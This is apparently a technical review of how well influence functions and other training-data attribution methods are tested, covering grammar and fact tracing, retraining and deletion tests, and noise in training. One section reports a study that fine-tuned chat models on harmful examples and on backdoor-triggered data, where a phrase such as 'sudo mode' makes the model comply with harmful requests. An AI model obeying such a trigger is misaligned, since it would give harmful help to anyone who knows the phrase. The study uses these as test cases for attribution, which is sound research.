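The researchers choose a property that a filter can recognise in text, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without the documents that contain the property. They keep only the queries that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, because the ability to answer these seems to depend on the removed documents. They then compute influence scores on the first model and measure the precision in the top 10, which is the share of the ten top-ranked documents for each query that contain the property.

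The design works only if the model learns the property from particular documents. If a model learns a skill from small contributions across the whole corpus, as it may with arithmetic, there is no separate set of responsible documents to remove. The existing tests therefore cover grammar and facts, and they provide only indirect evidence about reasoning.

### Four grammatical patterns

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. The largest model has 356 million parameters. They studied four patterns:

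- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- question words that must stay next to their noun, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?" (linguists call this a wh-island effect)
- negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore"
- reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"

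They ranked a sample of five million training sentences by influence contrast. The table shows the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the correct sentence, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The last three columns give the precision in the top 10.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
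|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98% | 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Wh-islands | 59% | 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Negative polarity items | 86% | 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Reflexives | 75% | 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns. The patterns are uncommon in the corpus, so choosing sentences at random would do much worse. Influence scores therefore contain information about which sentences the model learned a pattern from. For reflexives, however, about seven of the top ten sentences contain no reflexive.

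BM25 gets its perfect score on reflexives by matching a single word. The words shared by "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" cancel in the contrast, so BM25 searches only for "himself". The filter identifies reflexives by their spelling, so it counts every sentence with "himself" as correct. For negative polarity items, the two example sentences differ only in the word "not", so BM25 searches for "not" while the filter searches for words like "anymore", and BM25 does worse than K-FAC. It also does worse than K-FAC on quantifiers after "there".

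On wh-islands, BM25 did as well as K-FAC. This is puzzling because the two example sentences contain the same words in a different order, so BM25, which ignores word order, should give every training sentence a contrast of zero.

When K-FAC did find a sentence with the right pattern, the sentence usually contained the same word as the query. This was true of 96 per cent of the correct finds for reflexives, 99 per cent for wh-islands, 89 per cent for quantifiers and 79 per cent for negative polarity items. A query about "himself" rarely led to a sentence with "themselves", although both follow the same rule. This could mean the models learn each word separately, or that influence scores depend heavily on shared words. The contrast also makes this result more likely, because it measures the model's preference for one word over another.

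Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top-ranked sentences that lacked the pattern and judged most of them to be related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For negative polarity items, many of these sentences contained a negation or a polarity item but not both. But negation is common in English, so a comparison with random sentences would make this finding stronger.

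### How reliable the labels are

The precision figures depend on having correctly identified the responsible sentences, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

The filters make mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues checked two filters by hand, on 100 candidate sentences each. For quantifiers after "there", 93 per cent of the sentences that the filter selected had the pattern, and the filter found 78 per cent of the sentences that had it. For wh-islands, both figures were 62 per cent. A ranking method can therefore get credit for ranking an irrelevant sentence highly, or lose credit for ranking a relevant one highly.

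Some queries may also have passed the selection by chance. The experimenters trained each model once, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders. The full model was right and the filtered model wrong on 354 reflexive pairs, but the reverse happened on 103 pairs. If random differences between the two runs are equally likely to favour either model, about 100 of the 354 queries may have passed because of those differences rather than the missing sentences. For wh-islands, the counts were 191 and 49. This problem hardly affects the other two patterns, which had one reversal each.

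On 16 query pairs per pattern, the experimenters compared compressed K-FAC with the low-rank query gradients that Ruis and colleagues used. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20 to 0.75, but the precision of the low-rank method was at most 6 percentage points below that of the best compressed version. Two versions of the same method can therefore have similar precision while ranking the sentences quite differently, which is a reason not to read much into the rank of any single document.

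### Sentences that help without containing the pattern

To settle whether related sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" help a model learn reflexives, researchers can remove those sentences and train the model again. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical patterns.

The experimenters trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their starting parameters. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the correct sentence in a set of minimal pairs. They discarded every sentence in which a hand-written filter detected the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained the model with the same starting parameters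 and data order, which gives a cleaner comparison than changing the order. They tested the retrained model on minimal pairs that they had not used for the ranking.

For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies and, in a separate test, the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores. The table gives the average accuracy for five of the patterns.

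| Pattern | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without top BM25 sentences | Without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| "Only" with words like "ever" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
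| Reflexives, as in "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the top BM25 sentences usually lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. The clearest exception was questions with words like "ever", where accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent after removing the BM25 sentences, compared with 33.0 per cent after removing random ones and 3.7 per cent after removing influential ones.

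The influential sentences were also specific to their pattern, rather than just useful for language in general. Removing them lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on the other patterns by only 0.3 points.

For five patterns, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. This did less damage than removing influential sentences that lacked it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they chose the sentences with the pattern at random instead of by influence. They also removed only 13 to 87 per cent of the sentences with each pattern, so the model could still learn it from the rest.

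The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than the matched random sentences did, with an average BM25 score 15 to 33 per cent higher. The difference in structure was larger. For the 11 patterns where a comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. In one test pair, "themselves" must agree with "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". One influential sentence for this pair, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a reflexive and a plural subject but no relative clause.

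Some of the supposedly indirect sentences contain the pattern. The filter for agreement between determiners and nouns matches only nouns on a fixed list, so it misses phrases such as "those products". Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how often this happens.

It is also unclear how much grammar the models lost. A model that had forgotten a rule would choose correctly about half the time, but accuracy on one pattern fell to 6.3 per cent, so that model consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Removing the sentences that most favour the correct form leaves behind those that favour the incorrect form, which could make a model prefer the incorrect form even if it never had a firm grasp of the rule. The largest losses were mostly in patterns that the original models had learned poorly. The test pairs also use the same templates and limited vocabulary as the pairs used for the ranking,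 so some of the loss may be specific to these templates.

Despite these reservations, the experiment shows that influence functions can find sentences that affect what a model learns and that keyword search misses. It also changes how to interpret the precision figures in the previous experiment, where a top-ranked sentence without the pattern counts as a mistake even though it may have helped the model.

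The choice of cut-off also affects how well the rankings seem to work. For quantifiers after "there", 90 per cent of the 100 most influential sentences contained the pattern, close to K-FAC's 86 per cent in the top 10. Among the top 60,000, the share was 15 per cent, still much higher than the 1.2 per cent in the whole corpus.

### Tracing facts

Facts seem easier to trace than grammar, because a reader can tell whether a sentence states that Paris is the capital of France. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the task of fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They looked for facts that a pretrained model did not know, fine-tuned it on sentences that state them, and then checked whether attribution methods found these sentences among a small set of candidates.

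BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, beat both gradient methods and methods based on the model's internal activations. Akyürek and colleagues gave two possible reasons. The model may have nearly known some of the facts already, in which case the new sentences taught it little and had small gradients. The queries also shared many words with the sentences that stated the facts, which favours BM25.

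To reduce both problems, they built a second data set with 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and the relations between entities appeared in several wordings. The gradient and activation methods were much more competitive on this data set, especially when the wording varied. *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on a faster method of fact tracing, also shows how much BM25 relies on wording. When a program paraphrased the queries, BM25's precision and recall fell sharply. Surface features also affected TracIn, which tended to find sentences in which the same word was missing.

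These tests used fine-tuning data, and Akyürek and colleagues used few candidates per query. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts through an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages (about 160 billion tokens) and used 5,415 facts as queries. Each query consisted of an incomplete sentence and its correct completion.

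The number of candidates greatly affected the results. A separate test on Wikipedia sentences scored each method by the average of one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. A method scores 1 if this sentence always comes first and 0.25 if it always comes fourth. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 candidates, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. A reasonably good score in a small test therefore doesn't show that a method will work on a realistic corpus.

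For the web passages, Chang and colleagues used another language model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check, 13 per cent of the passages it accepted did not state the fact, and 11 per cent of those it rejected did. They also measured how much each passage changed the model's prediction by training the finished model for one step on that passage alone and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each query.

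| Method | First passage that states the fact (average of 1/rank) | Queries with such a passage in the top 10 | Change in probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Text-embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

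BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the correct answer about 2.5 times as much. BM25 choosing the wrong passages doesn't explain this difference, because in the test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for TrackStar's choices.

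### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

A document that states a fact may not change the model's prediction if the model has already seen that fact many times. Other documents can change the prediction without stating the fact, for instance by making the answer more likely in general.

The passages that TrackStar found show how this happens. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa. The top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia, and the next is a comment on a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in its title, so the model may be guessing the city from the name. When the question is whom Disneyland is named after, the top passage gives another example of the same relation, that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Another top passage gives a Dutch writer's birthplace as Amsterdam, which helps the model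 infer his native language.

For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact, and about another 40 per cent mention at least one of the two entities in it. The share that states the fact is lower for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues think this is partly because the model learns common facts early, so the gradients for those facts are small by the end of training. TrackStar also found more passages that state the fact as the models became larger and were trained for longer.

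*Under the Influence* reports similar results for facts. The experimenters trained one model on their openly licensed corpus and another on Wikipedia. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a fact and, if an entity was not too common, most sentences that mentioned only that entity. The best precision in the top ten was 35 per cent for the first corpus and 26 per cent for Wikipedia. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

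Unlike in the earlier studies, BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts here, mostly because of the influence contrast, which compares a correct statement with an incorrect one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the contrast removes "Paris", so BM25 searches only for "France". BM25 improved substantially when the experimenters ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

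Low precision for facts doesn't necessarily mean that the influence scores are wrong, because a sentence with only one of the entities counts as a miss even if the experimenters removed it. The removal also had a surprisingly small effect. Of the 659 facts that had enough support in the corpus and that the full Wikipedia model got right, the filtered model still got 398 right, or 60 per cent. It must have chosen many of these answers without any sentence that the filter recognised as linking the two entities. It might have relied on sentences that the filter missed, on names, or on how common each answer is. For the other 261 facts, the evidence that the removed sentences were responsible for the full model's correct answers is weak, because the filtered model also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to removing competing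 answers. For example, removing Warsaw may make the model more likely to choose Prague as the Czech capital.

Influence functions are meant to find documents that change a prediction, so it isn't fair to judge them only by whether they find documents that state the fact. But this defence could excuse almost any result, since it is usually possible to think of some way a document might have helped. It needs separate evidence that the documents affected the prediction.

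The single training step used by Chang and colleagues provides some of this evidence, but the test favours gradient methods because they predict the effect of such a step. The plain dot product predicts this effect most directly, but its top passages still raised the probability by only 0.04 points because it often chose long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

The more serious limitation is that the test, like the scores, starts from the finished model, so it can miss passages that mattered early in training. Retraining the model without the top-ranked passages, as in the grammar experiment, would be a better test. If the model failed to name Paris as the capital of France after retraining without the sentences that mention only Paris, but still named it after retraining without the same number of random sentences, the high ranks of the Paris sentences would be justified.

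Some documents are probably ranked at the top by mistake. For the question about where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar's top-ranked passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films. In the Wikipedia model, 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these rank highly because scaling gradients to unit length gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text. If so, their high rank is weak evidence of how much the model learned from them.

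Keyword search is better for finding where a model's claim appears in the training data, for example to check it or credit its source, as long as the wording is similar. Influence functions are more useful for finding what else pushes the model towards an answer, including a wrong one. The model answered 1,592 of Chang and colleagues' questions wrongly. When they traced these answers, TrackStar found a supporting passage for 28.5 per cent of them. Many of these supported answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" instead of "comedian" for Ricky Gervais. More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

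These results also weaken one of Ruis and colleagues' arguments for procedural knowledge, that the answers to reasoning steps rarely appear among the top 500 documents. Documents that state a fact often rank below documents that only mention one of its entities, even when the model knows the fact. Similarly, documents that contain 25 − 47 = −22 could rank low for a slope question even if the model learned the result from them.

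## Tests by retraining on changed data

The most direct check on influence scores is to retrain the model on changed data. Researchers use the scores to predict how the change will affect the model's behaviour, then retrain it and compare the prediction with its actual behaviour. They don't have to decide beforehand which documents taught the model something.

### Deleting top documents and drawing random subsets

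In a deletion test, experimenters score the training documents for a set of queries, delete the highest-ranked ones, train again from the same starting point, and measure how much worse the new model does on the queries. Losing any data can harm a model, so they also train a comparison model with the same number of random documents deleted. The grammar experiment that removed 60,000 influential sentences was a deletion test.

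The linear datamodeling score, which Hong and colleagues used to compare curvature approximations, relies on models trained on random subsets of the data instead. For each subset $S$ of the full training set $D$, the experimenters predict the log-probability $f$ of the query's completion by subtracting the estimated effects of all the missing documents:

$$\hat{f}(S) = f(D) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z \in D \setminus S} \text{score}(z, q)$$

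The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values, usually averaged over many queries. Here is an example with four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so for $n = 4$ subsets the rank correlation is

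$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.8$$

Four subsets are far too few for a real test. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a random guess would score that high one time in six. With 100 subsets, random guesses typically score within about 0.1 of zero.

The two tests can disagree because the deletion test depends only on the top-ranked documents, while the linear datamodeling score depends on every document. Suppose ten documents each have an effect of 1, and 10,000 others have no effect but receive scores with random errors of about 0.1. The ten documents will rank at the top, so deleting them will have a large effect. But the small errors add up across thousands of documents, and for subsets containing half of the data, the correlation between predicted and actual results would be only about 0.3.

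### The deletion tests of Ruis and colleagues

Ruis and colleagues ran deletion tests on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, scored the fine-tuning documents by their influence on 50 validation examples, deleted the top-ranked documents, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again five times with different random seeds. They compared deletions chosen by EK-FAC with deletions chosen at random and by single-checkpoint TracIn, which amounts to gradient similarity.

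One test used GPT-2 and Wikipedia text (the Wikitext-2 dataset) and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. The other two tests measured the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. The table shows the results for the largest deletions.

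| Dataset and measure | Documents removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| DROP, accuracy | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Deleting the documents EK-FAC selected did more damage than deleting random documents in all three tests. The DROP result most clearly supports using log-probability as a proxy for accuracy.

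The advantage over gradient similarity is clear only for perplexity. On DROP, the difference of 0.05 equals two or three of the 50 questions, and the two figures have reported margins of 0.05 and 0.06. With 1,000 documents deleted, TracIn did slightly better, leaving accuracy at 0.49 rather than 0.50. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters less on DROP and RACE because they trained for only one epoch on those datasets, compared with three on Wikitext-2.

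They also report a reverse test on Wikitext-2, which they describe as removing the documents with the most negative influence. The figures do not fit this description. For 50 random documents, the perplexity is 27.40 in this test but 22.09 in the other, and it falls as the number of documents rises. This pattern fits training on only the chosen documents, and one caption mentions retaining the top ones. On that reading, training on 50 documents chosen by EK-FAC gave a perplexity of 25.96, which is again lower than the results for TracIn (26.73) and random choice (27.40).

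These tests do not validate the claims about pretraining. On DROP, the experimenters removed a quarter of the fine-tuning data, whereas deleting the top 500 documents in the slope study would leave almost all similar documents in place, because the scored documents were only a small sample of the corpus. The fine-tuning tests also concern the last stage of training, while the pretraining scores depend on the assumption that fine-tuning leaves the effects of earlier documents intact.

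Even a successful deletion test on pretraining data would not show whether the top-ranked pages mattered for their method or their layout. To find out, an experimenter would also have to delete pages that share the layout but not the method, and test the model's slope answers in several formats.

### A negative result

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The paper later appeared in the 2025 Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but the figures here are from the December 2024 version. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each query belonged to the same group as the query.

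In the first of three tasks, the training set mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless ones, and the query was a harmful reply. In the second, the examples came from several classes, such as five emotions or ten types of arithmetic problem. In the third, some training examples contained a backdoor trigger, a phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

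The methods were gradient similarity, LiSSA, and DataInf, which inverts a separate curvature matrix for each training example and averages the results. The comparison method was RepSim, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on them resemble its activations on the query. The table gives the accuracy for Llama 2.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
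|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 80 | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten sentence transformations | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Ten types of arithmetic problem | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
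| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues assume that examples from the query's own group are the most influential. This assumption is well founded for harmful examples, because Llama 2 complied with 0.24 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. It is weaker for emotions, because an example of sadness can also teach the model how to format an answer about joy.

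Gradient similarity therefore failed most seriously on the harmful examples. With 20 harmful examples among 250, a random choice would be right 8 per cent of the time, but gradient similarity was right only 0.1 per cent of the time. Random noise would not produce a result that far below chance, so something must have consistently favoured harmless examples. One possible cause is gradient length, since a dot product gives higher scores to examples with long gradients whatever the query, as it did in the fact-tracing test by Chang and colleagues.

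Another possible cause is layout. For a reply about insider trading, DataInf ranked a harmless example about recycling paper first, and both replies are numbered lists. The recycling example may have made the harmful reply more likely by making lists more likely. A query that contrasts the harmful reply with a refusal would be better for finding what made the model comply.

Li and colleagues propose three causes of their own:

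- **Approximation error.** They argue that the Hessian has few directions with any curvature, so the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the score reduces to gradient similarity.
- **Uncertain convergence.** The accuracy of the influence methods changed erratically during fine-tuning, so the choice of checkpoint affects the result.
- **Parameters and behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply.

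The argument about curvature is incomplete, because gradients tend to lie in the few directions that have curvature, and damping hardly changes the correction along the steepest of them, however many flat directions there are. LiSSA's results were indeed almost the same as gradient similarity's, but stopping the algorithm too early could also produce this, because it starts from the uncorrected gradient.

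The argument about parameters does not apply to the influence score, because the score multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient. Two parameter changes of equal length can affect the query very differently if they point in different directions.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the examples that each method selected. On emotions and sentence transformations, RepSim's selections produced better models than the influence methods' selections did. On arithmetic problems, models trained on any method's selections did about as well as models trained on the full training set. This is stronger evidence than the group labels because it measures how the examples affect the trained model. However, they pooled the top examples for all queries, so a method that ranks the same few examples first for many queries may have had a smaller training set.

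The paper shows that three methods that need little compute can fail badly on fine-tuned chat models. It did not test EK-FAC, and in the tests by Ruis and colleagues, even gradient similarity did much better than random deletion on DROP. The answer to the question in the paper's title therefore depends on the method and the test.

### Repetition, distractors and the choice of benchmark

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* changes one property of the training data at a time to find out when attribution fails. The experimenters fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts and measured recall. If $N$ documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that the attribution method ranks in its top $N$.

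As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall on the invented functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding documents that imitated the question's format reduced TRAK's recall to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. All other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 even without these distractors. On a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded a recall of 0.32.

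RepSim did poorly throughout, although its results were near-perfect in the study by Li and colleagues. The wording of the queries may explain the difference. The design study deliberately worded its queries differently from the training documents, while examples with the same backdoor trigger share a phrase. RepSim may therefore have done well in Li and colleagues' study because it detected similar text, the weakness that control prompts are meant to expose.

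According to the design study, much of the failure occurs because tokens unrelated to the fact outweigh the few that state it. In one case, a document that taught the relevant rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds, which gives more weight to confident predictions, moved it to 12th.

The experimenters then ran a deletion test on an existing fact-tracing dataset, retraining with eight random seeds. With the usual loss, the largest deletion reduced accuracy by 30 per cent for EK-FAC, 8 per cent for TRAK and 7 per cent for the gradient dot product. With the log-odds loss, the reduction for TRAK rose to 40 per cent. When the experimenters also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the reduction was 46 per cent for EK-FAC and 23 per cent for the dot product. The choice of loss can therefore matter as much as the curvature correction.

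*DATE-LM* compares attribution methods on practical tasks: selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method is best on all of them, and simple baselines that do no attribution are sometimes good enough. The results also depend on how the benchmark sets up each task. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### Why the target is noisy

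The randomness of training limits how well any method can predict the result of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat{f}$ into two parts, where $f$ is the result of one training run and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average over many runs on the same data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

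A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but no method that uses only the data can remove the second, which comes from the random seed.

Testing a single document can therefore take a very large number of runs. Suppose deleting a document lowers a reply's log-probability by 0.01 nats on average, and the log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across seeds. It would take about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it to make the effect twice as large as its standard error.

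Noise also limits the linear datamodeling score. If changing the subset shifts the output by 0.05 nats and changing the seed shifts it by 0.1 nats, even perfect predictions of each subset's average output would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with single runs. Averaging 50 runs per subset raises this limit to about 0.96. A low score can therefore mean that the experimenters trained too few models per subset.

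In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the variation between training runs as part of what attribution should explain. They view each run as drawing one model from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and a training example can change that distribution in several ways. Its mean influence is the change in the average output, and its variance influence is the change in how much the output varies from run to run. A third measure, the Wasserstein distance, captures any change in the distribution.

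These measures can pick out different examples. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues fitted networks to a small set of points, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also found images of handwritten digits that an ordinary influence score would miss, because removing them mainly changes the variance. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

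They also prove, under some assumptions, that following a document's effect through a long enough training run gives the classical influence formula, even if the loss has many minima. This justifies influence functions for neural networks better than the original derivation does, but it does not make the estimate for any single run accurate.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a model's behaviour affects which data it trains on next, removing an early example also changes the later data. Retraining on the recorded data without that example would therefore give the wrong estimate of its effect.

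### Fixing the randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by asking how one training run would have turned out with different data. They fix the initial parameters and the data order, so any difference between two models comes from the change in data, and they use MAGIC's exact derivative to predict that difference.

MAGIC was tested by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the training examples, retraining, and comparing its predicted losses with the actual ones. Their agreement, measured by the linear datamodeling score, was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The best alternative method scored about 0.25 on the image classifier. On Gemma-2B, the alternatives, which included TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than random guesses.

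MAGIC's prediction is a straight-line approximation, like the classical influence score. Its success therefore suggests that, for small random deletions, the other methods lose most of their accuracy by approximating the line's slope rather than by assuming a straight line.

However, the comparison puts EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because EK-FAC does not use the order of the data and so cannot predict effects that depend on when an example appeared in this run. Its failure on Gemma is compatible with the successful deletion tests, where experimenters removed hundreds or thousands of top-ranked documents and averaged the results over several seeds.

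The better target depends on the purpose. Explaining why a particular model gave a reply requires the effect in that model's own training run, while choosing data for future models requires the average across runs. Ilyas and Engstrom say MAGIC can estimate this average by repeating the calculation for several seeds. MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight doesn't cause erratic changes in the output. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but they can often be modified to make them so.

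MAGIC uses one backward calculation per query to make its predictions for every possible subset of the training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries at once.

### Optimisers and learning rates

Other methods also follow the training run but use approximations to save computation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that one common approximation, assuming plain gradient descent, causes large errors. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. Leaving out one example therefore changes the later steps in ways that the usual formula ignores.

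Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with retraining. They removed an example from a single training step, kept everything else fixed, and measured the change in a validation loss. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
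| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling the right optimiser helped in every case, but lower learning rates also made a large difference. Each step adds an error because the method treats a nonlinear change as linear. Larger steps add larger errors, which accumulate until training ends, so estimates are worst for examples that appear early.

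This is discouraging for pretraining, which combines relatively high learning rates with very long runs. Influence functions that use only the final model avoid the accumulation of errors, but only by leaving out the history of training. Deng and colleagues found that, for choosing training data, estimating effects a limited number of steps ahead often works as well as, or better than, estimating them at the end of the run.

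### Effects that do not add up

Influence functions and MAGIC both predict the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up the effects of removing each one. This fails when one document can make up for the loss of another. Suppose two pages teach the same fact, and the log-probability of the answer is −1 with both pages, −1.1 with only one, and −5 with neither. Deleting one page lowers the log-probability by 0.1, so the predicted drop from deleting both is 0.2, but the actual drop is 4.

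Adding the individual effects can also overestimate the combined effect. If each page teaches one of two necessary steps, the log-probability might be −1 with both pages, −4 with only one, and −5 with neither. Deleting either page alone lowers the log-probability by 3, so the individual effects add up to 6, but deleting both pages again lowers it by 4.

Random deletions hardly test for this problem. If 100 pages teach a fact, removing a random 1 per cent of the corpus removes about one of them, and the chance of removing all 100 is practically zero. MAGIC's score of 0.97 therefore does not show that it could predict the effect of deleting every page about slopes. Tests that delete the documents a method selects can remove groups of related documents, but the method passes if this does more damage than deleting random documents, even if it badly underestimates the damage.

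A single training example can have little effect on an image generator's output. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) measured how much a generated image changes when the model is trained without one particular image, all images of one person, or all images by one artist. They kept the starting random noise the same and recorded the largest change that any single omission produced, which they call the counterfactual radius.

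Retraining for every omission would have required too many models, so the researchers built generators that average the outputs of several independently trained components. Each image, person or artist is assigned to a different combination of components, and all combinations are the same size. To remove one artist's influence, the researchers switch off every component trained on that artist's work. Every other artist still has at least one component left, because their combination is different but equal in size. Twenty components would be enough for 162,770 images, because there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them.

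Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on sets of between 256 and 162,770 images. For single images, people and artists, the radius fell as the training set grew, both in pixels and on a measure of image content. The decline is more striking because there are usually more possible omissions from a larger set, and so more chances for one to have a large effect.

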